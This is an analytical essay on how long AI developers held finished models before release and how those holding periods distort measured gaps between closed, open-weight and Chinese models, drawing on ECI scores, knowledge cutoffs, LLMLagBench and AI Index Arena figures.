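Suppose both developers improve by one point a month, the true lead is 12 months, and the follower releases its models immediately. The leader at first holds each model for two months, so the score gap is ten points and the lag is ten months. The leader then stops releasing for three months and afterwards holds every model for five months.

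| Months since the leader stopped releasing | Score gap | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 10 months |
| 3 | 7 points | 10 months |
| 9 | 7 points | 10 months |
| 11 | 7 points | 7 months |

The score gap falls during the three-month pause, while the lag stays the same until the tenth month, then falls when the follower passes the last model the leader released before the pause. Both falls come from the same pause, and the true lead is still 12 months, but an analyst could easily mistake the later fall for independent confirmation that the follower is catching up.

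In real data, a change in holding periods takes several months to show up in the measured lag. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI when it came out on 16 July 2026, and the first closed model above that score was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released on 5 March. That lag of about 4.4 months depends on how long OpenAI held the model before March. If closed laboratories began holding their models for longer in the spring, the lag for Kimi K3 doesn't reflect that change.

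A forward-looking chart would put the change in the right place, but only once the follower had caught up.

### How a real lead can look like zero

A score gap can also disappear completely while the leader is still far ahead. Suppose the leader has two models, A and B, and B is better:

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The leader completes A |
| 1 | The leader releases A |
| 6 | The leader completes B |
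| 10 | The follower completes and releases a model as good as A |
| 12 | The leader releases B |

In month 10, the two developers' best released models are equally good, so the score gap is zero. The threshold-crossing method counts from A's release and gives a lag of nine months. The true lead is ten months, because the leader completed A in month 0. Epoch's day-by-day rule, read literally, gives a lag of zero, because the frontier model that day is no better than the follower's.

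The score gap would be zero no matter how good B was. Measuring the gap from the public frontier also creates a floor effect, because the gap can't fall below zero. If the follower releases something slightly better than A in month 11, the follower sets the frontier itself, so its distance from the frontier is still zero.

In month 12 the leader releases B and seems to pull ahead suddenly. If its models improve by 15 points a year, its apparent lead over a follower still at A's level jumps from zero to 7.5 points, even though it has had B for six months. Counting time from the release of A avoids most of the error in this example, because the leader held A for only one month before releasing it.

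Something similar, though less extreme, happened when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts R1 at 139.7 and OpenAI's o1, released five weeks earlier, at 142.7, so the gap between the public models was three points. But OpenAI had already announced o3 on 20 December, and the version it released in April scores 147.1. If the December version was about as good, R1 was more than seven points behind the best model known to exist. At 14 points a year, three points is about two and a half months of progress and seven points is about six months.

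### Extrapolating a shrinking lag

These distortions are most misleading when someone extrapolates a trend. Suppose the true lead is eight months, the follower releases immediately, and the leader's holding period grows from two months to five across models completed over a year. As the follower matches those models, the measured lag falls from six months to three over a year. Extrapolated in a straight line, the lag would reach zero one year later. But it will stay at three months unless the leader's holding period keeps growing or the follower actually catches up.

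Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, a company that runs open models for its customers, made an extrapolation of this kind when he forecast, half-seriously, that open models would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. His straight line continues past a gap of zero, so it puts open models ahead of closed ones the following week. But by then, developers that catch up partly by learning from released models would have no better model to learn from.

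Growing holding periods at closed laboratories could have produced the shrinking lag that Dborin found, but his results on individual benchmarks suggest that they didn't produce most of it. Longer holding periods would shorten the lag on every benchmark. Dborin found that the lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. Open developers may have concentrated on coding, or coding tests may have become easier to train for, but a change in release dates alone would not explain why coding differed from most other benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* also contradicts the forecast, because its trend shows the gap growing since January 2025.

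As of early October 2026, the forecast date is two months away. Epoch AI's figures up to 1 September give the forecast little support, although they use the ECI rather than Dborin's index. Kimi K3 was the best open model, at 157.3, and Fable 5 was the best overall, at 162.5. Epoch's trend line for the frontier reaches 168.8 on 3 December, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175 for the next record-setting model.

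To reach that line on the day, an open model would have to score 11.5 points higher than Kimi K3 less than five months after Kimi K3's release. That is a rate of 30 points a year, whereas open models gained about 12 points a year between R1 and Kimi K3. A single release can far exceed the average rate. Kimi K3 scored 5.3 points higher than GLM-5.2, an open model that Zhipu had released a month earlier, but the forecast would require a gain about twice that size.

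## How long closed labs held finished models from 2021 to 2025

It is fairly well documented that closed labs held finished models for a long time in 2022. Holding periods probably shrank after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the evidence for this is thinner, and some capabilities still waited many months for release in 2025. A common view is that labs used to hold finished models for most of a year, and that competition after ChatGPT forced them to release much sooner. If so, release dates have hidden part of any real narrowing between leaders and followers.

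### Models that existed before ChatGPT

Google's waits were the longest. It announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021. It opened Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA, 22 months later, in March 2023, and only to people on a waiting list. Google described a larger model, PaLM, in April 2022 and released its successor, PaLM 2, in May 2023. These waits are weak evidence of a trend, because Google wasn't yet trying to sell its best language models to the public.

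OpenAI's holding period for GPT-3.5 is less clear. In March 2023, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a test run of the system it would use to train GPT-4. ChatGPT, which used a model from the GPT-3.5 series, came out roughly eight months after that test run. But developers could already pay to use other GPT-3.5 models during 2022, so the holding period was probably shorter than eight months.

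According to NDTV, Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and chose not to release it because doing so could have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. Thompson (2023) writes in *Timeline from OpenAI to Anthropic to Claude-Next* that the first internal version finished training in August 2022. Claude came out in March 2023, so Anthropic held it for more than three months by Amodei's account and about seven by Thompson's. If the early version was weaker than the one Anthropic released, the true holding period is shorter.

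GPT-4's holding period is the best documented. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of its training and its release, which implies that training ended on 8 August 2022. OpenAI gives only the month, so the period could be anywhere from 195 to 225 days, or 6.4 to 7.4 months. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model, partly because it worried that the launch would speed up the race between AI companies. It also consulted expert forecasters, who predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce this effect.

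Both companies therefore waited partly to avoid starting a race. That reason was much weaker once ChatGPT had started one, so it would make sense for holding periods to fall after March 2023.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

The next big advance, o1, doesn't fit that account well. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders estimate that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, which is longer than it held GPT-4. They count from November 2023, when OpenAI's internal reasoning project "Q*" already existed, to the release of o1-preview in September 2024.

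Ten months is best treated as an upper limit. An early prototype can be much weaker than the finished model, especially when the technique is new. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so early in its development that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. OpenAI could easily have had a working prototype in November 2023 but not reached o1-preview's level until the following summer.

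The evidence for o3 is better, because OpenAI showed it publicly before releasing it. Epoch AI's two dates for the model, 20 December 2024 and 16 April 2025, are 117 days apart, or 3.8 months. If the December model was at least as good as the April one, the holding period was at least that long, since OpenAI must have had the model for some time before showing it. If OpenAI kept improving o3 over the winter, it may have reached the April level later and held it for less time.

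Long waits still occurred in mid-2025. That July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it didn't plan to release a model with that level of mathematical skill for several months.

### The Financial Times report on safety testing

The claim that OpenAI began releasing models much sooner comes largely from a Financial Times story of 11 April 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises the story as saying that OpenAI cut safety testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 underwent six months of testing, while the people testing o3 had only days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week. *OpenAI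 cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter.

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, defended the practice, arguing that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed to efficiency gains from automated tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

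The report is good evidence that testers got less time, but much weaker evidence about holding periods, because testers can have a few days with a model that has existed for months. OpenAI had shown o3 to the public in December, so it had already had the model for at least 16 weeks on the day the story appeared.

The time between completion and release also includes tuning the model, building products around it, finding enough computing capacity to serve it and choosing a launch date. Testing can overlap with all of these, so it can start and end at almost any point in the holding period. It can even begin before the model is finished, because OpenAI tests "checkpoints", versions saved during development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

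The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 also suggests that testing time and holding time are separate. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites an earlier report that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests. If so, OpenAI set the launch date first and fitted the testing in before it.

Treating testing time as the holding period would considerably overstate the change. Testing time fell by almost six months between GPT-4 and o3. OpenAI held GPT-4 for at most 7.4 months, and it held o3 for at least 3.8 months if the December version was as good as the released one. In that case, the holding period fell by at most 3.6 months.

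### Knowledge cutoffs as an upper limit

For most models, nobody outside the company knows when training ended. But developers often publish a *knowledge cutoff*, the latest date covered by a model's training data. A model that has learned from text written in August can't have finished training in July. The time from cutoff to release therefore has to cover three things:

cutoff to release = preparing the data + training + holding period

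A lab can't hold a finished model for longer than the time between the end of its training data and its release, but the holding period can be much shorter. OpenAI's training data for GPT-4 ended in September 2021, about 18 months before the release, but OpenAI held the finished model for only about seven of those months.

Training-data cutoffs are risky for measuring trends in holding periods. If the time from cutoff to release falls, the company may be holding its models for less time, or it may just be training on fresher data. A cutoff proves that holding periods shrank only if the whole interval from cutoff to release is shorter than a known earlier holding period.

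OpenAI's model pages, as collected in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), give GPT-5.2 a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025. OpenAI released the model 102 days later, on 11 December, so it held the finished model for at most 3.4 months, compared with at least 6.4 months for GPT-4.

Shared cutoffs can make the upper limit on holding time almost useless. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both have a cutoff of 30 September 2024, but OpenAI released them in August and November 2025, so the upper limit is 10.2 months for GPT-5 and 13.4 for GPT-5.1. The extra three months are just the time between the two releases, and GPT-5.1 wasn't a new level of capability, since Epoch AI gives it almost the same ECI score as GPT-5.

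Google's cutoffs are even less useful for estimating holding periods. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash, released that December, both have a cutoff of January 2025. This puts the upper limit on the holding period at under three months for 2.5 Pro and more than 11 for 3 Flash. An analyst who treated these limits as actual holding periods would conclude that Google's holding period had quadrupled in nine months.

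Anthropic also reuses data. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a training data cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, and for two models released in February 2026. For some models, Anthropic also publishes an earlier "reliable" cutoff, up to which their knowledge is most extensive. For Opus 4.5, this is May 2025. The later cutoff should be used to set an upper limit on the holding period, because even a small amount of text from August means that Anthropic was still training the model that month.

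A developer can add newer text late in training, after the model already has most of its skills. The training data cutoff then limits how long the developer could have held the final version, but an earlier version of similar ability could have existed for longer.

### How LLMLagBench detects cutoffs

Developers don't always publish cutoffs, and models often give wrong answers when asked for their own. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates cutoffs by testing models on news events.

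A language model drafted roughly 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. A manual check left 1,713 questions whose answers nobody could have known before the event. Questions about scheduled events, such as the date of a public holiday, were excluded. One example asks who was shot dead outside a New York hotel in early December 2024. The final set has about seven questions for each week.

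Each model answers all the questions, with an instruction to admit when it doesn't know. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 2 by how well they match the correct ones. To check the scoring, two people rated 500 of the answers, and their ratings agreed closely with the automatic scores.

An algorithm called PELT then goes through the scores in order of event date and looks for points where the average changes abruptly. It splits the timeline at those points, with a penalty for each split so that it adds one only where the change is clear. The last sharp drop should be close to the end of the training data.

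For several closed models, the estimated training cutoff was close to the one the developer published. xAI's Grok 4 scored about 1.7 out of 2 on events up to late 2024. On later events, its score fell sharply and its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77%. xAI gives November 2024 as the cutoff, although prompting Grok 4 for the date returned November 2023. For GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the last detected drop in score was in the same month as the published cutoff.

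Other models had several drops. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and almost zero on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained it first on data up to early 2023 and then on a smaller amount of newer text, which is the complication with late additions described above.

The method can also place the cutoff much too early. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it gave a cutoff of September 2023, ten months before OpenAI's stated date. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the last drop came in June 2024, but the published cutoff is January 2025. A model trained on only a little text about the last few months before its cutoff will answer most questions about those months wrongly. Some models also won't answer questions about events after a date chosen by the developer, even if their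 training data covers those events.

A detected cutoff can reduce the upper limit on the holding period only if it is later than the published one. xAI's stated cutoff for Grok 3 is November 2024, but LLMLagBench found that the model had good knowledge of events until mid-December. Grok 3 came out on 19 February 2025, so xAI held it for little more than two months at most, if the version tested was the one released in February.

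### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, there is both a published cutoff and the statement by Amodei, in late January 2025, that training took place 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two models under that name, one in June 2024 and an improved one in October. They were about seven and three months old when Amodei wrote, so his statement allows four answers:

| Version | If training ended 9 months earlier | If training ended 12 months earlier |
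|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Held for 2 months | Held for 5 months |
| October 2024 | Held for 6 months | Held for 9 months |

Amodei almost certainly meant the June 2024 version, because elsewhere in the same essay he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. That implies a holding period of two to five months. Taken alone, the statement is consistent with a holding period much shorter than GPT-4's or somewhat longer.

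His range could also be the whole period when Sonnet was trained, since in the same sentence he dated DeepSeek's training to November and December, which sounds like a period. If so, Sonnet's training ran from about late January to late April 2024, and Anthropic held the model for a little under two months.

Anthropic's published data cutoff for the June version, April 2024, also suggests a short hold, because it means training ended no more than 80 days before release. The date surprised the software developer Willison, who expected the data to stop before training began. Adding newer data late in training would explain it. LLMLagBench found two drops in Sonnet's knowledge, in September 2023 and March 2024, which would fit a model that Anthropic trained mostly on older text and then updated.

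So the best estimate is that Anthropic held Sonnet for two months. Five months is still possible if Sonnet had most of its ability by January and Anthropic added the spring text during later tuning. Amodei's dates gave a difference of one to four months between the holding periods of Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. If Anthropic held Sonnet for two months, the difference was close to one month.

### The dated evidence

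The table below covers the closed models with some evidence of a completion date. Where the only evidence is a cutoff, the holding period shown is an upper limit, counted from the start of the month if the developer gives no day.

| Model | Evidence of completion | Release | Holding period | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google announced it in May 2021 | March 2023, in Bard (limited) | At least 22 months | Firm dates, but a research model |
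| PaLM | Google described it in April 2022 | May 2023, as PaLM 2 | About 13 months or more | Firm dates, but a different version |
| GPT-3.5 | Trained around March 2022 | November 2022, in ChatGPT | Up to 8 months | Approximate; related models came out earlier |
| Claude 1 | Existed before ChatGPT, perhaps by August 2022 | March 2023 | 3 to 7 months | Executive's recollection and an outside timeline |
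| GPT-4 | Training ended in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 6.4 to 7.4 months | Good: OpenAI's own document |
| Claude 3 Opus | Data to August 2023 | 4 March 2024 | Up to 7.1 months | Upper limit only |
| GPT-4o | Data to 1 October 2023 | 13 May 2024 | Up to 7.4 months | Upper limit only |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trained in early 2024; data to April | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months, probably about 2 | Fairly good: chief executive and cutoff |
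| o1-preview | Q* existed by November 2023 | 12 September 2024 | Up to 10 months | Weak: the early system may have been much worse |
| o3 | Shown on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | About 4 months or more | Firm dates, but the versions may differ |
| GPT-5 | Data to 30 September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | Up to 10.2 months | Upper limit only |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Data to July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | Up to 3 months | Useful upper limit |
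| Claude Opus 4.5 | Data to August 2025 | 24 November 2025 | Up to 3.8 months | Useful upper limit |
| GPT-5.2 | Data to 31 August 2025 | 11 December 2025 | Up to 3.4 months | Useful upper limit |

Cloutier and colleagues describe GPT-4o as an attempt to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. OpenAI had reached roughly the same level of capability in 2022, so how quickly it released GPT-4o matters less here than the model's fame suggests.

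The sample may also be biased toward long holding periods. Companies have little reason to publish completion dates, and executives are more likely to mention a model they held back for months than one they released immediately. This would affect the early part of the table most, because it relies on such statements, while the later part relies mostly on cutoffs.

### How far ahead insiders are

In early 2025, some observers of the labs wrote of a trend towards long periods of internal-only use, a view supported by OpenAI's work on o1. Others thought that holding periods had stayed the same or become shorter, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports that view.

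In 2026, Buck and Anders estimated that a job inside a leading AI company would give a well-connected safety researcher about as much useful information as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Employees they asked gave similar answers. They think competition now leads companies to release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluation, and that OpenAI "probably can't afford to sit on a leading model for seven months anymore".

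The 2.5-month estimate covers everything useful for making AI safe, including how companies train their models to behave and how managers react to warning signs, so it is not a holding period. It also compares an employee with an outsider who already hears a lot of gossip, and an employee learns the secrets of only one company. OpenAI's staff, for example, had no special warning of how good DeepSeek-V3 would be. Still, the estimate would be hard to reconcile with holding periods of seven months or more at most companies.

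Buck and Anders think the trend could reverse if one company's AI systems speed up its own research. A company confident of its lead has less reason to release its best model and more reason to keep it for internal work.

If progress speeds up, the same holding period can hide more capability. A lab that holds each model for three months is about four points ahead of what the public can see when progress is 15 ECI points a year, and 7.5 points ahead when progress is 30 points a year.

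### How much holding periods shrank

The best comparison is between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because both are OpenAI models. OpenAI held GPT-4 for at least 6.4 months and GPT-5.2 for at most 3.4 months, so the holding period fell by at least three months. Anthropic's cutoffs for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 give similar upper limits on holding periods in late 2025.

The shortest plausible holding period is harder to estimate. Anthropic puts a date in the names of many of its model versions, which can be compared with the release dates in Epoch AI's table. The date for Claude Opus 4.5 is 23 days before its release, the date for Opus 4 is eight days before, and the date for Sonnet 4.5 is the release day. If these dates mark when Anthropic settled on the final version, a finished model waited up to about three weeks. A working version must have existed before that, so one month is a reasonable lower estimate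 for the holding period.

That gives a holding period of one to four months in late 2025, compared with about seven for GPT-4, so the leading closed labs' holding periods probably shrank by three to six months. The fall was uneven. Anthropic was probably down to about two months by June 2024, and its later cutoffs don't show a further fall. OpenAI took longer to release o3, and perhaps o1.

This range counts GPT-4 as complete when pretraining ended. If holding periods are counted from the end of all tuning instead, GPT-4 could have been held for a few days and Opus 4.5 for three weeks, so holding periods would not have shrunk. The end of pretraining is a suitable date for GPT-4's exam skills, but the reasoning models of 2025 reached their level of ability later in training, so their holding periods are probably in the lower part of the range.

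The range also applies only to general-purpose models that companies released. A gap measured on mathematics could include a longer holding period, because OpenAI planned to wait several months before releasing any model with the gold-medal math skill of its July 2025 model.

If followers' holding periods stayed the same, release dates understate by three to six months any narrowing of the lead from GPT-4's level of capability to that of late 2025.

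## How long open-weight and Chinese developers held their models

Leading closed labs probably shortened their holding periods between GPT-4 and late 2025. Release dates can therefore exaggerate how fast open-weight and Chinese developers caught up only if those developers shortened their own holding periods by more.

Shorter holding periods among followers could explain much of a collapse in the measured lead only if followers held their models for a long time around 2023. Meta and DeepSeek have published enough about their training to show that they could have held their models for only a fairly short time. Chinese developers held their chatbots longer in 2023, partly because they needed government approval, but that affected chat services more than downloadable weights.

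### Meta's Llama models

Meta was one of the main open-weight developers in 2023. According to the model card in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained the model between January and July of that year, and some of the tuning data was from July. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, so it held the final tuned version for at most 17 days.

The base model was ready earlier, and for exam-type skills the end of pretraining is the better completion date, as it was for GPT-4. Pretraining can't have started before January. If it took two months, the base model was ready on 1 March at the earliest, and Meta held it for at most 4.6 months. The true figure is probably lower, because this assumes that pretraining started on New Year's Day. (The pretraining data ends in September 2022, ten and a half months before release, but Meta didn't start training until four months after that cutoff.)

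Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, has a better upper limit on its holding period. When Meta (2024) released two smaller Llama 3 models on 18 April, it said that its models with over 400 billion parameters were "still training" and showed results from an early version. Meta released the finished model on 23 July, 96 days later, so the holding period was under 3.2 months, even counted from the end of pretraining.

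Much of that time probably went into further training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, and Meta collected new human ratings of the model's answers in each. If all six rounds came after the April announcement and took a week each, the tuned model was ready less than eight weeks before release. In April, Meta also wrote that it was embracing "the open source ethos of releasing early and often" so that outside developers could use models that were still in development.

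For later Llama models, only knowledge cutoffs are available, and these are much less useful. Pęzik and colleagues list a cutoff of August 2024 for Llama 4 Scout, released on 5 April 2025, which gives an upper limit of 8.1 months on the holding period. For Llama 3.3 70B the limit is over a year, because Meta gave it the same December 2023 cutoff as Llama 3.1.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek probably held V3 and R1 for only a short time before releasing them. Its holding periods matter most for the claim that the gap collapsed, because these two models convinced many people that it had.

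DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the full training run as 2.788 million GPU-hours, which is 1,361 hours, or 57 days, on the whole cluster. Post-training used only 5,000 of those GPU-hours, or about two and a half hours on the cluster, although preparing the data for it must have taken longer.

Amodei dated DeepSeek V3's training to November and December 2024. A 57-day run that started on 1 November would have ended on 27 December, the day after DeepSeek released the model. The run therefore doesn't quite fit Amodei's dates and may have started slightly before November, but the dates leave little room for a long wait before release. If any of the training took place in December, DeepSeek held V3 for at most 25 days. However, Amodei runs a competitor and may not know exactly when DeepSeek trained the model.

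DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, so R1 can't be older than that base. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, to reason using reinforcement learning alone, and its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the training time as about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1.

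By Amodei's dates, the V3 base was ready on 1 December at the earliest. Adding eight days for R1-Zero gives 9 December, so DeepSeek had this level of reasoning for at most six weeks before releasing R1. R1's results include programming problems published in January, so DeepSeek was still testing it that month.

DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series as a teacher when it tuned V3, so it had some kind of reasoning model before 26 December. That model could have been built on an older base, in which case the six-week limit doesn't apply to it. But it was probably weaker than the released R1, which had a better base.

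The holding periods of the leading Chinese models that followed are unknown. Epoch AI lists release dates for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (25 July 2025), Zhipu's GLM-4.6 (30 September) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (6 November), but no completion dates for these models or for Kimi K3 in 2026. Treating DeepSeek as typical of Chinese open-weight developers in 2025 is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one for companies competing to have the best open model.

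### China's approval process for public AI services

Chinese developers also had to comply with the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from anyone whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice included public chatbots. The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* requires providers to submit a safety assessment report when they file.

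The Measures call this a filing, but it worked more like a licence, and TechNode's *Baidu opens Ernie Bot to public after regulatory approval* (2023) describes it that way. Baidu, a Chinese search company, announced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023. At first only some users could try it, according to The News International's *China's Baidu rolls out ChatGPT-like bot to catch up*. Baidu opened it to the general public on 31 August, five to six months after the announcement.

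Other developers opened their models to the public on the same Thursday as Baidu. *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (Fan, 2023) names eight organisations that did so after receiving approval, including ByteDance, Zhipu and MiniMax. They can't all have finished their models on the same day, so the approval date must have determined the release date for at least some of them.

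But Baidu kept improving Ernie Bot during the wait, so the company probably held the August level of capability for less than five months. According to Engadget's *Baidu opens up its ERNIE generative AI to the public*, Baidu said in August that the bot could now analyse data and produce results faster. It's also unclear how much of the delay was regulatory, since the government published the final rules only in July.

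The evidence that approval later became faster is indirect. DeepSeek put V3 and R1 into its own public chatbot when it released the weights, so any regulatory step for those models must have finished within the few weeks available. Officials may have become quicker, or DeepSeek may have started the process before training ended. The Measures also let providers modify an existing filing, so a company with an approved chatbot may have had less to do when it replaced the underlying model.

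The approval process may not have mattered much for open-weight models, even in 2023. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service, and they don't mention downloadable weights. On a plain reading, a Chinese developer could publish a model's weights while its chatbot was still waiting for approval.

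Ernie Bot's wait is therefore relevant to comparisons between American and Chinese chat services, but it is of little use for measuring the gap between open and closed models.

### Open models that came out late or not at all

Some open releases took longer in 2025. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss twice that summer. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the launch planned for the following week would have to wait for more safety tests, because OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out. The model came out on 5 August, 25 days later.

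This delay probably didn't affect the measured gap, because gpt-oss wouldn't have been the best open model in July either. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, scores 139.6 on the ECI, and DeepSeek's updated R1, available since 28 May, scores 141.8, though the margins of error overlap.

gpt-oss is also a strange kind of follower. OpenAI had released the closed model o3-mini, which scores 141.0, on 31 January. It therefore had roughly this level of capability at least six months before it published weights at that level. If a leading closed developer had the best open model, the open–closed gap would mostly measure how long that developer chose to wait, rather than how long anyone took to catch up.

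Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 series, in April 2025 while it was still in training, then postponed its release. Press reports attributed the delay to disappointing results, so Meta may not have had a finished model worth withholding. If it did have one, release dates make open developers look further behind than they were.

Neither case helps the argument for a false collapse, which needs followers to have waited less.

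### When Chinese flagships are closed

For a while, "Chinese" and "open-weight" were almost interchangeable in this debate, because China's best models were open-weight and led other open models. Treating the terms as equivalent became less reliable when some Chinese developers began keeping their flagship models closed, a shift that continued in 2026. Alibaba, for example, offered Qwen3-Max only through an API in September 2025. The French developer Mistral had done the same with Mistral Medium 3 that May.

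At first this made no difference to the measured gap. Epoch AI scores Qwen3-Max at 145.28 and Alibaba's best open model from July at 145.26. But a larger difference between a company's closed and open models would make the US–China lag diverge from the open–closed lag. Suppose a Chinese developer's closed flagship matches an American model from four months ago, while the best open model matches one from eight months ago. The US–China lag is then four months and the open–closed lag is eight. An analyst who had been using open models to represent China would see the Chinese lag double, although Chinese developers were no further behind.

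The opposite mistake is to treat the closed flagship as open because the company's earlier models were open. In this example, that would cut the measured open–closed lag from eight months to four.

The two lags would also diverge if companies published weights long after opening hosted access. Kimi K3's weights came out only 11 days after hosted access opened. If developers started waiting six months, the open–closed lag would grow by almost six months, while the US–China lag would stay the same.

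### How much followers' holding periods shrank

These are the most useful dates for estimating the change:

| Model | Evidence of completion | Release | Holding period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base model | Training started in January 2023 or later | 18 July 2023 | Up to 4.6 months, if pretraining took two months |
| Llama 2, tuned model | Tuning data up to July 2023 | 18 July 2023 | Up to 17 days |
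| Ernie Bot | Shown in March 2023 | 31 August 2023 | Up to 5 or 6 months; chat service only |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Still in training on 18 April 2024 | 23 July 2024 | Up to 3.2 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Training continued into December 2024, according to Amodei | 26 December 2024 | Up to 25 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Built on the V3 base | 20 January 2025 | Up to 6 weeks |

Given these dates, open-weight developers' holding periods could have fallen by at most about four and a half months. That would require Meta to have finished the Llama 2 base model by the beginning of March 2023, and the leading open developers of 2025 to have released their models on completion. Holding periods could instead have grown by up to six weeks, if Meta released Llama 2 almost immediately and DeepSeek held R1 for as long as the dates permit.

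The holding period more likely fell by one to three months. Meta must have had the Llama 2 base model for some time before July, because it still had to tune the model, and DeepSeek's waits were short however they are counted. This estimate compares two companies, but so does the measured lag, which depends on whichever developer has the best open model at the time. If a model counts as complete only after all tuning, the fall was at most 17 days.

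Shorter holding periods at open-weight developers could therefore have created at most about four and a half months of apparent convergence between 2023 and 2025, and probably no more than three. For Chinese chat services, the maximum is about six months, if Ernie Bot was as good in March as in August and later services opened as soon as their models were ready. These estimates assume that the leaders' holding periods stayed the same. Those probably shrank too, so the net reduction in the measured lag was smaller, and the lag may even have increased as a result.

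## Did the gaps really collapse in 2024 and 2025?

Holding periods probably shrank more at the leading closed labs than at open-weight developers. If so, release dates understate how much the followers caught up. But the claims of a collapse depend on a few models, and OpenAI may have held one of them, o1-preview, for longer than it held GPT-4. If it held o1-preview long enough, release dates could show a collapse that didn't happen.

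### What the AI Index reported

The most widely quoted figures come from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It relies heavily on the Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a score on a scale based on chess ratings.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put the best closed model 8.0% ahead of the best open one in January 2024 and 1.7% ahead in February 2025. Over the same period, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% to 1.7%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) extended the figures back to May 2023 and forward to March 2026. It gives no exact figure for the US–China gap in May 2023, but Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-4 scored over 1,300 points then and the best Chinese model scored under 1,000.

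| Arena gap | May 2023 | Low point | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open–closed | 174 points | 7 points (August 2024) | 49 points |
| US–China | Over 300 points | 5 points (February 2025) | 39 points |

The two collapses are less independent than they look. In the 2025 edition, both February 2025 gaps are the 23-point difference between a Google model at 1,385 and a DeepSeek model at 1,362. The DeepSeek model was both the best open model and the best Chinese model, so one release narrowed both gaps.

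The later edition puts the US–China gap for the same month at five points instead of 23, with OpenAI's o1 as the leader. It uses Arena scores with "style control", which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. Since DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, the open–closed gap that month must also have been about five points.

Stanford HAI says that by March 2026 the open–closed gap had "reopened" and the US–China gap had "effectively closed", although the two gaps differed by only ten points and both were well above their lows. The wording probably reflects how far each gap had fallen since 2023.

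The percentages aren't very meaningful, because the zero point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave the predicted results the same but cut the 15.2% lead that Stanford HAI gives for May 2023 to about 8%. Expected win rates are a better measure. By the standard chess formula, a model 174 points ahead should win 73% of comparisons, one 49 points ahead 57%, and one seven points ahead 51%.

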